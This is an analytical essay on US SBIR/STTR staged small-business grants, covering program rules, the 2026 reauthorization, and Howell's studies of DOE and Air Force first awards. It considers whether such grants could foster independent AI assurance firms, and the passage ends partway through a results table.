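# Staged small-business innovation grants as a model for AI assurance startups

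## What are SBIR and STTR, and what is AI assurance?

Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) is a United States program under which federal agencies reserve part of their research budgets for small companies. Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR) is a smaller program with nearly the same rules, except that the company must work with a research institution such as a university. Both programs pay in stages. Companies first receive a small award to test whether an idea is feasible, and some of those that finish this work then receive a much larger award to develop it. Since 1982 the two programs have put more than $81 billion into over 34,000 companies, according to the University of Washington's *Trump signs SBIR/STTR reauthorization bill into law*.

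AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. US agencies have used staged awards through SBIR for four decades to fund work on products such as medical devices and radio chips. The policy question is whether such awards could also help to grow a market of independent firms that check AI systems.

### Where the money comes from

The staged design goes back to Roland Tibbetts, who joined the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 1972 after 20 years in industry. According to NSF's history of the program, small technology firms that sought federal research money then met fierce opposition from other recipients of that money. Tibbetts wanted a three-phase structure that would support these firms' research and push them to sell something. Congress created SBIR in 1982 and STTR in 1992.

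Agencies fund both programs from their research budgets, not from separate appropriations. Each agency that spends $100 million or more a year on extramural research (research that it pays outsiders to do) must set aside 3.2% of that spending for SBIR. Agencies that spend $1 billion or more must set aside another 0.45% for STTR. An agency with $2 billion of extramural research must therefore reserve $64 million for small firms through SBIR and $9 million through STTR, which leaves that much less for universities and large contractors to compete for. Eleven agencies currently run SBIR programs, and six of them also run STTR programs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). In fiscal year 2022, agencies committed $4.4 billion through SBIR and $662 million through STTR. The Department of Defense accounts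 for roughly half of the total.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) writes the common rules, but each agency picks its own topics and winners. This matters because the agencies want different things. The Department of Defense may buy what it pays a company to invent, whereas NSF mostly doesn't buy the products it funds and hopes that private investors and customers will pay for them.

### One company's path through the phases

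Suppose a five-person company with an idea for a cheap sensor that detects methane leaks applies to NSF. Its size is typical, since 94% of the awardees that NSF describes had fewer than 10 employees. To be eligible, the company must be for-profit, operate mainly in the United States and have no more than 500 employees, affiliates included. US citizens or permanent residents must own more than half of it. As an exception, a company majority-owned by investment firms can still apply for SBIR money at agencies that choose to allow it, as long as no single investment firm owns more than 50%, according to OpenGrants' *What are SBIR and STTR grants?*

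Before applying anywhere, the company has to register in several government systems. The National Institutes of Health warns that this can take its new applicants six weeks or longer (NIH, 2026). NSF then asks for a short "project pitch" that covers the innovation, the technical challenges, the market and the team. NSF replies within a few weeks and, if the project fits, invites the company to submit a full Phase I proposal.

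*Phase I* pays for a feasibility study, usually over six to twelve months. SBA's *Policy Directives* require agencies to choose competitively, based on technical merit, feasibility and commercial potential. An agency may fund several rival approaches to the same problem. It cannot count venture capital investment in an applicant's favor or require matching money at this stage. These restrictions make sense if the aim is to reach companies that investors haven't yet backed. The methane company uses its award to build a rough prototype and measure what concentrations it can detect.

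*Phase II* pays for about two years of further development. Every company that received a Phase I award may apply. The agency must judge each proposal on its Phase I results, technical merit and commercial potential, and it doesn't have to fund any of them. Ordinarily only Phase I awardees can compete, but Congress lets some agencies skip the first stage when a company can show feasibility by other means. In a defense solicitation that opened in October 2026, seven of the 13 Air Force topics went directly to Phase II, at $2 million each, according to Granted AI, a commercial site that tracks such calls.

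*Phase III* is the sale or use of the result, and SBIR money does not pay for it. The methane company might sell sensors to gas utilities, or raise private capital to manufacture them. It might also sell to the government. An agency that wants to buy or extend technology from earlier SBIR work can give the company a contract without another competition, and SBA tells agencies to do so as far as practicable. Phase III contracts have no cap on size or number, and the company remains eligible even if it has outgrown the 500-employee limit.

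None of this guarantees a buyer. People in the field call the gap between a working prototype and a paying customer the "valley of death", and the programs' design leaves companies at the start of it. A few companies stay in the first two phases instead, winning one award after another. In September 2026 SBA published a stricter rule for them, to take effect on November 15. A company with more than 25 Phase II awards in five years must earn at least 33% of its revenue outside Phase I and Phase II awards, rising to 50% a year later, or lose the right to seek new Phase I awards for a year. In an example in SBA's *Updated Minimum Performance Standards for Commercialization* (2026), a company with 30 Phase II awards fails because its outside revenue is $1.2 million of a $4 million total, or 30%.

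Sources list different award amounts for each phase because SBA adjusts its limits for inflation and agencies have some discretion over what they offer. SBA sets a guideline amount, which agencies may exceed by up to half without its permission. The resulting ceilings were originally $225,000 for Phase I and $1.5 million for Phase II. By October 2024 they had risen to $314,363 and $2,095,748, according to SBA's *About SBIR and STTR*. OpenGrants gives newer figures of $323,090 and $2,153,927, which it attributes to SBA's website. NSF still advertises $305,000 for Phase I. Agencies need SBA's permission to exceed the ceilings, and many stay well below them. For example, NASA's 2026 STTR awards for Phase I were $225,000 each, according to its *Phase I* page.

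The government takes no equity in the companies it funds and doesn't own their intellectual property, as SBA's *America's Seed Fund* states, but it does get a license to the data and software from the project. It may use them internally, and once a protection period ends, it may use them royalty-free for any government purpose and let contractors do so on its behalf.

Qualcomm, the maker of mobile phone chips, is the usual example of a company that went from early awards to commercial success. In its first five years it won eight Phase I and four Phase II awards from the Department of Defense and NSF, which helped it develop a new type of semiconductor for wireless communication. At least half of its Phase I projects therefore had no Phase II award in that period, as should happen in a staged program. *SBIR and STTR Reauthorization and the Future of Small Business Innovation* (2026), from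 the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that cofounder Irwin Jacobs valued the awards both as capital and as "stamps of approval" for private investors. The case illustrates how the program can work, but it isn't evidence about the average award, because Qualcomm is famous for having succeeded and its founders might have found the money elsewhere.

### Why a government would pay in stages

The standard economic case for taxpayers funding this research, rather than leaving it to investors, begins with spillovers. When the methane company works out how to build its sensor, other companies learn from its patents, products and former employees. The company can't charge them for most of what they learn, so it will invest less in research than would be best for everyone. Cohen, Feldman and Stern, writing in Issues in Science and Technology (2026), report that for every patent from a company with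 Department of Energy SBIR or STTR money, other firms and inventors produced three more that benefited from its spillovers. About 60% of the spillovers stayed in the United States. Patents are a crude measure, since many are worthless, and all three researchers took part in the official reviews of the programs they praise. Still, the true ratio could be well below three to one without the spillovers being negligible.

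Spillovers justify subsidizing research in general, but they don't explain why the money should go to small young firms. The argument for funding these firms is that investors can't easily tell whether something like an untested sensor is good, and the founders, who know more, have every reason to sound confident. Good projects can therefore go unfunded because they look the same as bad ones. Cohen and colleagues describe the resulting gap as work that is too applied for academic grants, too uncertain for much private capital and too early for ordinary government purchasing. An award could help by paying for a prototype that shows whether the technology works, or by telling investors that expert reviewers liked the company. Economists have tried to measure whether first awards raise later venture funding, and through which of these routes. The risk is crowding out, where public money pays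 for work that investors would have funded anyway.

That leaves the staging itself, whose value comes from learning cheaply before spending more. A little algebra makes clear when this works. Suppose that a share *p* of projects would succeed, that each success is worth *V* to society, and that full development costs *C*. If the agency funds every project outright, its average return per project is

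*pV* − *C*.

Now suppose that the agency first pays *c* for a small test. Good projects pass it with probability *h* and bad ones with probability *f*, and only projects that pass go on to full development. The average return becomes

*phV* − *c* − [*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*]*C*.

The agency saves *C* on each project it stops, but it pays for the tests and loses the good projects that wrongly fail them.

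Suppose a test costs $300,000 and development costs $2 million, close to the SBIR ceilings. Suppose also that one project in five is good and that a good project is worth $15 million (both numbers are invented). Funding every project without testing returns $1 million per project. With a fairly accurate test, which 90% of good projects and 20% of bad ones pass, the return rises to $1.72 million, and the agency spends less than half as much. If the test instead passes the same share of projects at random, the return falls to $40,000, so staging has almost no value in this example unless the first stage helps tell good projects from bad ones.

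The model understates the benefits of staging because it treats Phase I as only a test, when the work is usually part of the development too. It also understates the drawbacks, because it leaves out the time and staff a small company loses while waiting for the next decision. With both included, the case for staging still depends on how well somebody can judge a project between stages.

### A new competition is not a milestone payment

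A funder can make that judgment in two quite different ways, which descriptions of SBIR often confuse. It can hold a new competition, or it can use a milestone gate. With a milestone gate, the funder and company agree in advance on a test, such as whether the sensor can detect methane at a given concentration in outdoor air, and the funder releases the next payment when the company passes.

SBIR awards are competitive, so the methane company may meet every technical target in Phase I and still get nothing in Phase II because other proposals looked better or the budget ran short. It may also win after missing a target, if reviewers think it learned something valuable. This flexibility is useful in research, where the right target often becomes clear only during the work, and it lets the agency compare projects. But the company can't promise an investor or a new employee that good results will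 bring in the second award, and it may have to keep its team together while the agency decides.

A milestone gate gives the company more certainty, but it relies heavily on the test. Someone must write the test before the work begins, and the company will then build whatever passes it. This is probably fine for a methane sensor, but less so where a result can pass the test without being useful to anyone. The two methods can also be combined, with a competition for entry and milestones afterwards, and Congress recently allowed this in SBIR.

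### The lapse of 2025–26 and the new law

SBIR and STTR need Congress to renew their authority, which lapsed on September 30, 2025. Senator Ed Markey had proposed extending the programs for a year and reforming them later, while Senator Joni Ernst insisted on reforms first. For more than six months, according to CSIS, agencies could not open new competitions or commit new funds. A company that finished Phase I that autumn could not win a Phase II award until the spring, however good its results were. Staged funding has this weakness even when the test at each stage is sound, because each stage adds a point at which the money can fail to arrive.

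President Trump signed the renewal on April 13, 2026. The *Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), Public Law 119-83, extends both programs to September 30, 2031 and lets agencies carry unspent 2026 money into the following year. It also adds the Department of Energy and NASA to the agencies that may skip Phase I and requires agencies to cap the number of proposals per company.

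Much of the act concerns security. Agencies must now assess whether an applicant poses a security risk, including by reviewing its cybersecurity practices, patents, employees, foreign owners and investors, and licensing deals. They must reject a company with a risky connection to anyone on certain government lists, such as the list of Chinese military companies. They must also reject a company if the evidence of risk comes mainly from a classified source, or if the agency determines that the risk warrants a denial. An agency should tell the company why it was rejected, as far as national security allows, and the company may apply again in a later round.

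The other big change is a new, much larger Phase II award, the "strategic breakthrough" award, which provides up to $30 million over at most 48 months. To qualify, a company must already have won at least one Phase II award, show through market research that its technology is an effective solution, and match the award dollar for dollar. The match must be new money raised as a result of the award, from private investors or from government programs other than the first two phases of SBIR and STTR. The Department of Defense sets further conditions, including that at least 20% of the match come from its own non-SBIR funds. An agency can pay the full sum in one award or in a series tied to production or development milestones. SBIR therefore now allows milestone gates, but only in these largest awards, for companies that have already won a Phase II award, with or without a Phase I award first.

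Published summaries disagree about how much agencies may spend on breakthrough awards. The Congressional Research Service puts the limit at 0.5% of an agency's SBIR funds. The statute sets it at 0.5% of the agency's extramural research budget, with the money coming out of the SBIR allocation, and *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Brings New Opportunities and Obligations to Consider* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, reads it the same way. An agency with a $10 billion extramural research budget would have $320 million for SBIR. On the Congressional Research Service's reading, it could spend $1.6 million a year on breakthrough awards, far too little for a $30 million award. Under the statute, it could spend $50 million, or nearly 16% of its SBIR money, which would leave noticeably less for companies seeking ordinary awards.

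### What AI assurance is

*Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief by Dias for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, defines AI assurance as assessing and communicating whether an AI system, or a component of it, is trustworthy. The term covers several kinds of work that are quite different in practice.

An *evaluation* measures how a system behaves. Dias gives an example from India, where caste is a prevalent basis of discrimination. A well-known set of test questions for bias in language models covers age, gender, race, religion and several other attributes, but not caste. To build a version for India, local evaluators went through the existing question templates by hand and changed or added some. They had people check that the templates made sense in context, translated them into seven languages, had human translators verify the results, and developed new metrics. They had to do all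 of this, which was most of the labor, before they could run the first experiment.

In an *audit*, someone compares a system, or the organization that uses it, with a written requirement. For instance, an employer that screens job applications with AI might hire an auditor to review its records and a sample of the system's decisions, and report whether they comply with discrimination law. The auditor may use evaluations, but the product is a judgment about compliance, which is of little use if readers don't trust the auditor.

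A *security service* protects a system against people who want to steal or misuse it. For example, a developer might pay a firm to try to extract customers' data from its customer-service chatbot and then help fix the weaknesses it finds. Simulated attacks like this are called red teaming.

Developers can do all of this themselves or hire outside firms. Universities and civil society groups sometimes do it without any contract. A *third-party assurer* is a firm or institute that checks a system it neither built nor deploys. Such a firm isn't necessarily independent, since the developer may well be its only customer.

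SBIR's existing rules would fit only some of this work. Applicants must be for-profit companies, so a nonprofit institute can't apply, though it could be the research partner in an STTR project. The programs pay for research and development, which SBA defines broadly enough to include the design of new methods. Developing a new test for caste bias would seem to qualify, but running the same test for a fiftieth client would not. A firm would have to support itself through this repeat work in Phase III.

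The question is whether staged awards could grow an independent market of firms that evaluate, audit and secure AI systems for developers. The awards can't do much if these firms mainly lack something other than money, such as access to the systems they are supposed to check. The firms also need customers once the awards end. Gas utilities can buy a methane sensor, but it is less obvious who would pay for an honest report on a company's own AI model, or how the firm writing it would stay honest when that company is paying. Finally, someone has to judge between stages whether a firm's work is good. A reviewer can test a methane sensor by releasing a known amount of methane, but there may be no known right answer for checking a test of whether an AI system is trustworthy.

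## How much did first-stage grants raise later venture funding?

The best evidence on the effect of a first award comes from the Department of Energy (DOE), because its officials rank applicants and keep the rankings. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) used these records to compare companies that narrowly won a Phase I award with companies that narrowly lost. Winning about doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from roughly 10% to 19%. This result looks solid for the companies studied. Howell also argued that the grants worked because they paid for prototypes, not because investors took them as a sign of quality. That explanation is plausible, but it rests mostly on ruling out the alternatives.

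### How the department ranks applicants

The study covers two DOE offices, one for fossil energy and one for energy efficiency and renewables. Howell (2014) describes how these offices choose grant recipients in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, an early draft of the article. Each year officials set narrow competition topics, such as solar-powered water desalination. Three outside experts from national laboratories and universities review each application for its technical approach, cost-effectiveness and likely commercial impact. Officials then rank the applicants, using the reviews and their own judgment.

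The officials who rank the applicants send their list to a separate SBIR office, which sets the number of awards based on budgets and other commitments, then funds companies from the top down. An average competition has about ten applicants and 1.7 awards. DOE keeps the rankings and the losers' names confidential, and Howell could use them only because she held an unpaid position there. Her broadest comparisons use about 5,000 applications from 1995, when the rankings begin, to 2013.

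### Why the cutoff makes a fair comparison

Comparing all winners with all losers would be misleading. If officials pick companies well, the winners would have raised more money even without the grant. A regression discontinuity avoids much of this problem by focusing on companies near the cutoff.

Suppose a methane-sensor company comes second in a competition with two awards, and a rival comes third. The company gets $150,000 and the rival gets nothing, although officials ranked them next to each other. If the SBIR office had funded only one award, both would have lost. Neither the companies nor the officials ranking them know where the cutoff will fall, so which of the two gets the grant depends a lot on chance.

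To pool hundreds of competitions, Howell renumbered the ranks from the cutoff. The lowest-ranked winner gets 1, the next winner up gets 2, and the highest-ranked loser gets −1. She then estimated an equation that, in simplified notation, is

*Y* = *k* + *τW* + *f*(*R*) + *aY*₀ + *bX* + *e*.

Here *Y* is 1 if a company raised venture capital at any time after the decision and 0 if it didn't, and *W* is 1 if it won the award. The study estimates *τ*, the amount that winning adds to the chance of raising venture capital. *R* is the renumbered rank, and *f*(*R*) is a line or curve that accounts for any gradual tendency of better-ranked companies to do better, so that *τ* measures only the jump at the cutoff. *Y*₀ records whether the company had raised venture capital before it applied, and *X* covers other characteristics, mainly the number of earlier SBIR awards. The constant *k* differs for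 each competition, so a solar company is compared with its rivals for the same award and not with a coal company from ten years earlier. The error term *e* covers everything else that affects whether a company raises venture capital.

According to the online appendix to Howell's *Financing Innovation*, the lowest-ranked winners and highest-ranked losers looked mostly alike before the decision, as they should if the two groups are comparable. About 9.1% of these winners and 8.4% of these losers had already raised venture capital. The winners had an average of 15.2 earlier SBIR awards, and the losers had 14.2. None of the ten characteristics she checked differed significantly on a standard two-sided test.

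This doesn't fully settle the matter, since officials know things about applicants that no dataset records. Small competitions are also a problem, because the second of ten applicants could be much better than the third, while neighbors in a ranking of thousands would be nearly identical. Howell checked for this in her draft by pretending that the cutoff lay one rank higher, between two winners, and found no jump there. If neighboring ranks usually differed a lot in quality, some of that difference should have shown up.

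### What changed after a first award

When Howell compared only the lowest-ranked winner and highest-ranked loser in each competition, winning raised the chance of venture funding by 9.8 percentage points. Comparing two companies on each side of the cutoff gave her preferred estimate of 9.0 points. Using every ranked applicant and fitting a curve for rank gave 7.2 points. Fitting separate curves to winners and losers gave as much as 23 points, but those curves are hard to estimate when competitions have only one or two winners. Nine points seems a reasonable and slightly cautious summary.

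The venture money also came quickly. Winners were 5.8 percentage points more likely than near-losers to have raised it after one year, and 7.5 points more likely after two. On average, crowding out can't have been the main effect. If the grants had simply replaced money that venture investors were about to put in, winners should have raised venture capital no more often than near-losers, and probably less often.

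The results for other outcomes changed between versions of the research. They changed again in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019), a follow-up for DOE that matched about 70% of the companies to Census Bureau records. In the comparison below, "citation-weighted" patents are counted by how often later patents cite them.

| Effect of a Phase I award on | Howell's 2014 draft | Howell's published article and appendix | Howell's 2019 follow-up |
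|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 2.7 times as many within three years; no effect on citations | Citation-weighted patents up at least 30% | Citation-weighted patents up about 30%, or to 2.5 times as many, depending on the model |
| Revenue | Share with any sales up from 52% to 63% | Large positive effect | 15% more revenue |
| Staying in business | No clear effect | Up 11 to 15 points | No effect on failure |
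| Going public or being acquired | Up 3 to 4 points | Up 4 to 5 points | No effect on acquisition |

The patent results agree in direction, but their size depends heavily on the statistical model. The 2019 follow-up reports both "30% more" and "2.5 times as many" for the same companies. This can happen when a few companies account for most of the citations, as they do here, with an average of 12 and a standard deviation of 117. The follow-up's summary also misstates "2.5 times as many" as a 250% increase, which would be 3.5 times as many. The National Academies' summary of the published article uses the lower figure of at least 30%, which is safer to quote.

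Revenue rose in every version, but the draft only records whether a company had ever sold anything, so some of those sales may have come before the award. The follow-up avoids this problem by using annual revenue. It also finds that winners had about 19% more employees and a 29% larger payroll than they would have had without the award.

The main disagreement is over whether first awards helped companies survive. The draft estimated a gain of about 4 points, too imprecise to distinguish from zero, while the published appendix reports a large and statistically significant gain. Howell also listed survival among the benefits in 2022, in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*. But Census records, which are better for identifying closed businesses than the web searches used in the draft, showed no effect on failure. Definitions may explain part of the disagreement, since the draft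 counted acquired companies as not surviving. The effect of first awards on survival is best treated as unknown.

### What nine extra companies cost

One hundred awards of $150,000 cost $15 million. If nine more companies raise venture capital as a result, the government has paid about $1.7 million for each additional company. The other 91 awards went to companies that would have raised venture capital anyway or that never did.

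This price is only a rough estimate. The margin of error on the nine-point effect runs from about four to 14 points, so the price could be anywhere from $1.1 million to $3.7 million per company. The calculation also uses the later award size, while the effect is an average over 18 years in which DOE raised the award in steps. In the appendix, awards of $100,000 in 2008–09 raised the chance of venture funding by 8.6 points, and awards of $150,000 in 2010–11 raised it by 18 points, which implies prices of about $1.2 million and $0.8 million. The difference can't all be attributed to the extra $50,000, because the second period also included an economic recovery and a surge of federal stimulus money.

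The biggest omission is Phase II spending. In 2012 DOE spent $38.3 million on 257 Phase I awards and $111.9 million on 111 Phase II awards. At that ratio, 100 Phase I awards lead to about $44 million of Phase II spending. If Phase II adds nothing to venture funding, as Howell found, the two phases together cost about $6.5 million per extra venture-backed company.

Applicants bear costs too. Founders and investors told Howell that one application can take one or two employees two months of full-time work. At 1.7 awards for every ten applicants, 100 awards require nearly 600 applications. If they all took that long, companies would spend about 100 to 200 person-years applying. Assuming a modest $100,000 per person-year, that comes to $10 million to $20 million, about as much as the grants themselves.

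On the other hand, the price is calculated as if venture funding were the only benefit. It leaves out patents, sales and jobs at companies that never raise venture capital, as well as what other companies learn from the research. Venture funding is also only a sign that an investor thought a company was worth backing, and many of those companies fail.

Howell's draft also considers whether the grants would have been worth making as venture investments. Funding all the winners between 1995 and 2013 would have cost a venture firm $620 million. She estimates that the winners' later public offerings and acquisitions came to about $5.2 billion, after an average wait of 8.6 years. To earn 30% a year, the firm would have needed to own 114% of the companies. Allowing for sales and public offerings still to come lowers this to 46%, still far too much to demand for $150,000. This suggests that investors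 weren't foolish to pass on these companies as a group, since nobody could tell which ones were worth funding.

### Stamp of approval or working prototype?

An award might attract investors because they take it as a sign that government experts liked the company, which is the certification effect. It might instead pay for work that shows whether the technology functions, which is the prototyping effect. Howell also considers what she calls the valuation effect. A founder with $150,000 in the bank can sell investors a smaller share of the company, which may make a deal possible however the founder spends the money.

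If grants raise venture funding by certifying to investors that a company is good, an agency could review companies and publish a list of the best at a fraction of the cost. But if grants help because they fund prototyping, the agency has to pay for work whose results investors can inspect for themselves.

Howell uses a simple model to separate these effects. Suppose investors score each company's technology and know that the average startup scores 50. Their reading of any single company is noisy, so their best estimate lies somewhere between the reading and the average:

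estimate = (1 − *α*) × average + *α* × reading.

The weight *α* is the variance of true quality divided by the variance of true quality plus noise. It is near 1 when readings are reliable and near 0 when they are mostly noise.

If *α* is 0.25, investors estimate the quality of a company with a reading of 80 at 57.5, barely above the average of 50. If a working prototype raises *α* to 0.75, the estimate rises to 72.5. For a company with a reading of 30, the same change lowers the estimate from 45 to 35. Prototypes therefore raise investors' estimates of promising companies while lowering their estimates of weak ones. Because investors only fund companies near the top, more companies get funded as a result. Certification would instead raise the average that investors assume for grant winners, say from 50 to 60, which would help every winner whether or not its technology is good.

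The rankings can be used to test whether awards helped companies by certifying their quality to investors. An award is only good information about quality if officials can recognize quality, in which case higher-ranked companies should do better later, both among winners and among losers. Howell found instead that the chance of venture funding was roughly flat across ranks and jumped at the cutoff. In competitions with one award, the first-ranked company did much better than the second. In competitions with two, the first and second did about equally well, and the gap was between the second and third. A rational investor who knew this would ignore the award. This doesn't reflect especially badly on the officials, since Howell notes that a well-regarded venture firm's scores of proposals had no predictive power in another study.

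She also interviewed about 30 investors, and nearly all dismissed the awards' value as a signal. Matthew Nordan, then at the venture firm Venrock, said, "SBIRs have no signal value." He said he would care about a grant only if it gave the company time to prove its concept. A few investors saw a small positive signal.

The rank test is clever but has some weaknesses. Evidence of one is in the published appendix, where Howell uses raw ranks instead of distance from the cutoff. With award status and company characteristics held constant, companies ranked ninth were about 14 percentage points less likely to raise venture capital than companies ranked second. The pattern is uneven (companies ranked tenth and eleventh did better than those ranked ninth), but it suggests that officials may spot weak proposals even if they can't rank the good ones.

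A more serious problem, which the test can't address, is that investors don't see who applied and lost. Suppose the companies DOE ranks are better than the average energy startup, but their order is random. Investors would then learn from an award that a company was in the better group, but they wouldn't know that the losers were too. Certification would therefore produce the pattern Howell found, with outcomes flat across ranks except for a jump at the cutoff. Howell acknowledges that certification could also work if investors wrongly believed that DOE picks well.

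Howell found that Phase II awards had no measurable effect on venture funding, which is decent evidence against both the certification and valuation explanations. DOE judges companies a second time with more information, so a Phase II award ought to be a better certificate than a Phase I award. It is also several times larger, so it should have a bigger valuation effect. The evidence is weakened by the unusual mix of companies that applied for Phase II.

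The remaining explanation is prototyping, which also fits the rise in patents. Her example is Oscilla Power, a Seattle company that makes electricity from ocean waves. It won a Phase I award in May 2011 to build and test prototypes, and raised $1.6 million from venture investors that November. Its chief executive said the test results had helped, but the award had no value as a certification.

But DOE doesn't monitor how companies spend Phase I money, so Howell can't show that the companies that built prototypes were the ones that raised funds. The speed of the effect also doesn't show whether prototypes or certification caused it. More than half of the gain in venture funding appeared within a year. Phase I work should take nine months, so a company could finish a prototype and close a deal within the year, but certification would work at least as fast.

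Others give certification more credit than Howell does. ITIF (2017), a technology policy think tank, attributed her results partly to SBIR's peer review, an interpretation she argues against. Marcus (2018), which compares clean-energy startups that won research grants with similar startups that didn't, also treats the grants as signals. An older study of medical research companies, *Biomedical Academic Entrepreneurship Through the SBIR Program*, found that companies completing Phase II were more likely to raise venture capital afterwards, and considered this consistent with certification. But those companies had also spent about two years developing their products, so investors may have been responding to a better product instead. Neither study has data on losing applicants ranked just below a cutoff, so Howell's evidence is stronger. It suggests that prototyping is more likely to be the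 main cause, though certification may also play some role.

### Why Phase II did so little

Phase I grants of $150,000 substantially raised later venture funding, but another $1 million in Phase II added little. Much of this surprising difference comes from which firms applied for Phase II. In Howell's data, 37% of Phase I winners never applied. Of these, 19% raised venture capital within two years of their first award, compared with 9% of those that applied and lost, and 8% of those that applied and won.

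Of every 100 Phase I winners, 37 did not apply for Phase II, and about seven of those 37 raised venture capital. Of the 63 that applied, only about five raised it. DOE was therefore choosing Phase II winners from a pool that lacked most of the companies that had quickly attracted investors.

Howell's follow-up gives several reasons why companies didn't apply, based on interviews with grantees and officials:

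- Some were no longer eligible, because outside investors had come to own more than half of the company.
- Some had changed their business strategy since Phase I.
- Some had raised private money and found that another federal application wasn't worth the trouble.
- Some had learned in Phase I that their idea didn't work.

The last of these is what staged funding is meant to achieve. The ownership rule is harder to defend, since it shut companies out for succeeding at something DOE wanted them to do. Howell blames the eligibility rules for much of the problem, but it's unclear how much difference they made, because a company with $10 million of venture money might not bother to apply under any rules.

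The estimates for Phase II are also less reliable than those for Phase I. Few companies compete for each award, which makes comparisons around a cutoff imprecise, and the 2019 follow-up simply compares winners with losers. If DOE picks the better companies, that method should overstate the benefits of Phase II. Even so, Howell found no effect on employment, revenue or wages. Phase II roughly doubled citation-weighted patents, but the gain per dollar was much smaller than for Phase I.

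Her draft therefore proposed moving money from Phase II to Phase I. DOE's 2012 Phase II budget would have paid for about 750 more Phase I awards, which she calculated would multiply the program's effect on venture funding by at least 2.5. The more cautious follow-up says this is not a recommendation. Some companies may apply for Phase I only because Phase II exists, and Phase II pays for later work that might not lead to patents.

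Adding 750 awards would also mean funding roughly two-thirds of applications, since the 257 Phase I awards made in 2012 imply about 1,500 applications at the usual ratio of awards to applicants. Howell measured what happens to companies near the existing cutoff, where fewer than one applicant in five wins. We can't tell from her results what a grant would do for a company ranked sixth or seventh out of ten, and the raw ranks give some reason to worry about that.

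The Phase II result shows that a second award has little effect on venture funding for the companies that still want it. The $1 million might still have helped the companies that left, or might help in a field where private investors are less interested in successful first-stage work.

### Which companies gained most

If the grants work by relieving a shortage of money, they should matter most to companies that investors know little about. Howell's draft results mostly fit this prediction. An award raised the chance of venture funding by 17 percentage points for companies no more than two years old and by 9 points for older ones. The gain was under 5 points for companies at least ten years old.

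Patenting followed a similar pattern. In the 2019 follow-up, winners no more than two years old produced 12 times as many patents within three years as comparable losers, though losers typically had very few, so the multiple is measured from a low base. Companies with no earlier patents also gained more than those with some. The effects were smaller for companies that had already won many SBIR awards.

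Differences between technologies were just as large. The gain in venture funding was 18 points in immature sectors such as solar, wind and geothermal, and 7 points in mature ones such as oil, gas and coal. For solar companies alone it was 25 points. For coal and natural gas, Howell couldn't distinguish the effect from zero, but with only 108 coal applications, she could have detected only a very large effect.

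In the published analysis, hardware companies gained more than software companies. This fits the prototyping explanation, because a small company can often build a software demonstration without a grant but has to build a wave generator to test it. The result is less encouraging for AI assurance firms, whose products are mostly software and expert work.

First-stage grants had a larger effect on later venture funding when venture capital was scarce nationally, as they should if they fill a funding gap. But the effect was also larger in cities with a lot of venture investment, where companies should find money more easily. Howell calls this a puzzle. Perhaps a prototype only helps a company raise venture capital if there are investors nearby to show it to.

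### How far the result carries

A regression discontinuity measures the effect on companies near the cutoff. It can't show how the grants affected the strongest applicants, who might have raised money anyway, or how they would affect the weakest. Outcomes varied little among the upper ranks, so the result may also hold for somewhat stronger and weaker companies, but this is an extrapolation.

The study also covers two offices of one agency, which fund energy technology but don't buy it. NYU Stern's *SBIR Grants Boost Successful Outcomes for Clean-Energy Startups* describes the field's development cycles as long, risky and capital-intensive. Prototype grants suit these conditions because investors have a lot to lose by guessing wrong and can learn a good deal from a small test. The same grant might do less in a field where companies can demonstrate a product cheaply, or where investors doubt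 that a product has customers rather than that it works. Results do differ in other parts of SBIR, including the Air Force program that Howell studied later.

Grants may help winners raise venture funding without increasing the total number of venture-backed companies, because venture firms have limited money and may back a grant winner instead of another startup. Howell checked whether winners took money from the losers in their own competitions. Venture firms tend to invest close to home, so if winners did, the gap between winners and losers should be wider when both are in the same city. The gap was 12 points within cities and 10 points across them, a difference small enough to be chance. She couldn't run the same check on companies that never applied. The nine extra venture-backed companies per 100 awards may all be additional to the economy, or some may have received funding that would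 otherwise have gone to startups that don't appear in DOE's records.

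## Should the government name the technology it wants?

First awards from the Department of Energy (DOE) about doubled a company's chance of raising venture capital, but for years the Air Force's first awards had no such effect. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the difference to how the Air Force chose its topics. Winning an award helped companies raise venture capital, obtain patents and sell to the military outside SBIR when they could propose their own ideas, but not when the Air Force specified the technology it wanted.

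There is good evidence that the open competitions worked, but weaker evidence that they worked because they were open, since they also differed from the others in ways that had little to do with the choice of topic.

### How the two kinds of competition worked

In a Conventional topic, the Air Force describes a product and companies compete to develop it. For example, it requested a conductive coating to replace the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In an Open topic, which the Air Force first ran in May 2018, a company can propose any technology that it thinks the Air Force might use. The methane-sensor company would have no reason to compete to develop the coating, but it could enter an Open competition by offering to find gas leaks on air bases.

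The Air Force held about three rounds a year, each with one Open topic and many Conventional ones (61 in the second round of 2019). Both kinds went through the same review, in which government evaluators independently scored each proposal's technology, team and commercial potential. The Air Force then funded proposals in order of total score, highest first, until the money ran out.

A Conventional Phase I award paid $150,000 for nine months of research. An Open award paid about $50,000 for three months. The winner had to look for a part of the Air Force that might buy its product and write a report on whether the product could meet the need, but didn't have to build anything. Open competitions were also much larger and less selective, averaging 275 applicants and 147 winners, compared with 14 and 2.5 for a Conventional topic.

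Howell and colleagues had data on 21,365 proposals from 6,701 companies between 2003 and 2019, with a gap in the middle because many of the evaluation records no longer exist. Their main sample is the 2,283 companies that applied for the first time in 2017–19 and had never won an SBIR award. Of these, 1,056 entered Open topics and 1,227 entered Conventional ones. The outcomes run to January 2023, at least 37 months after the last award.

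As in the DOE study, the method is a regression discontinuity. To estimate both programs at once, Howell and colleagues use two terms for winning:

*β*₁*W* + *β*₂(*W* × *O*).

*W* marks a winner, as before, and *O* is 1 for an Open topic. The effect of a Conventional award is therefore *β*₁, and the effect of an Open award is *β*₁ + *β*₂. For later defense contracts, *β*₁ is −8.6 percentage points and *β*₂ is 20.0, so the Open effect is 11.4 points. The method works better for Open topics, which have hundreds of applicants, than it did for DOE's small competitions.

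### What winning changed

The table gives the effect of winning in percentage points, first for the main sample and then for all proposals since 2003, where a company can appear more than once.

| Effect of winning on the chance of | Conventional, main sample | Open, main sample | Conventional, all proposals | Open, all proposals |
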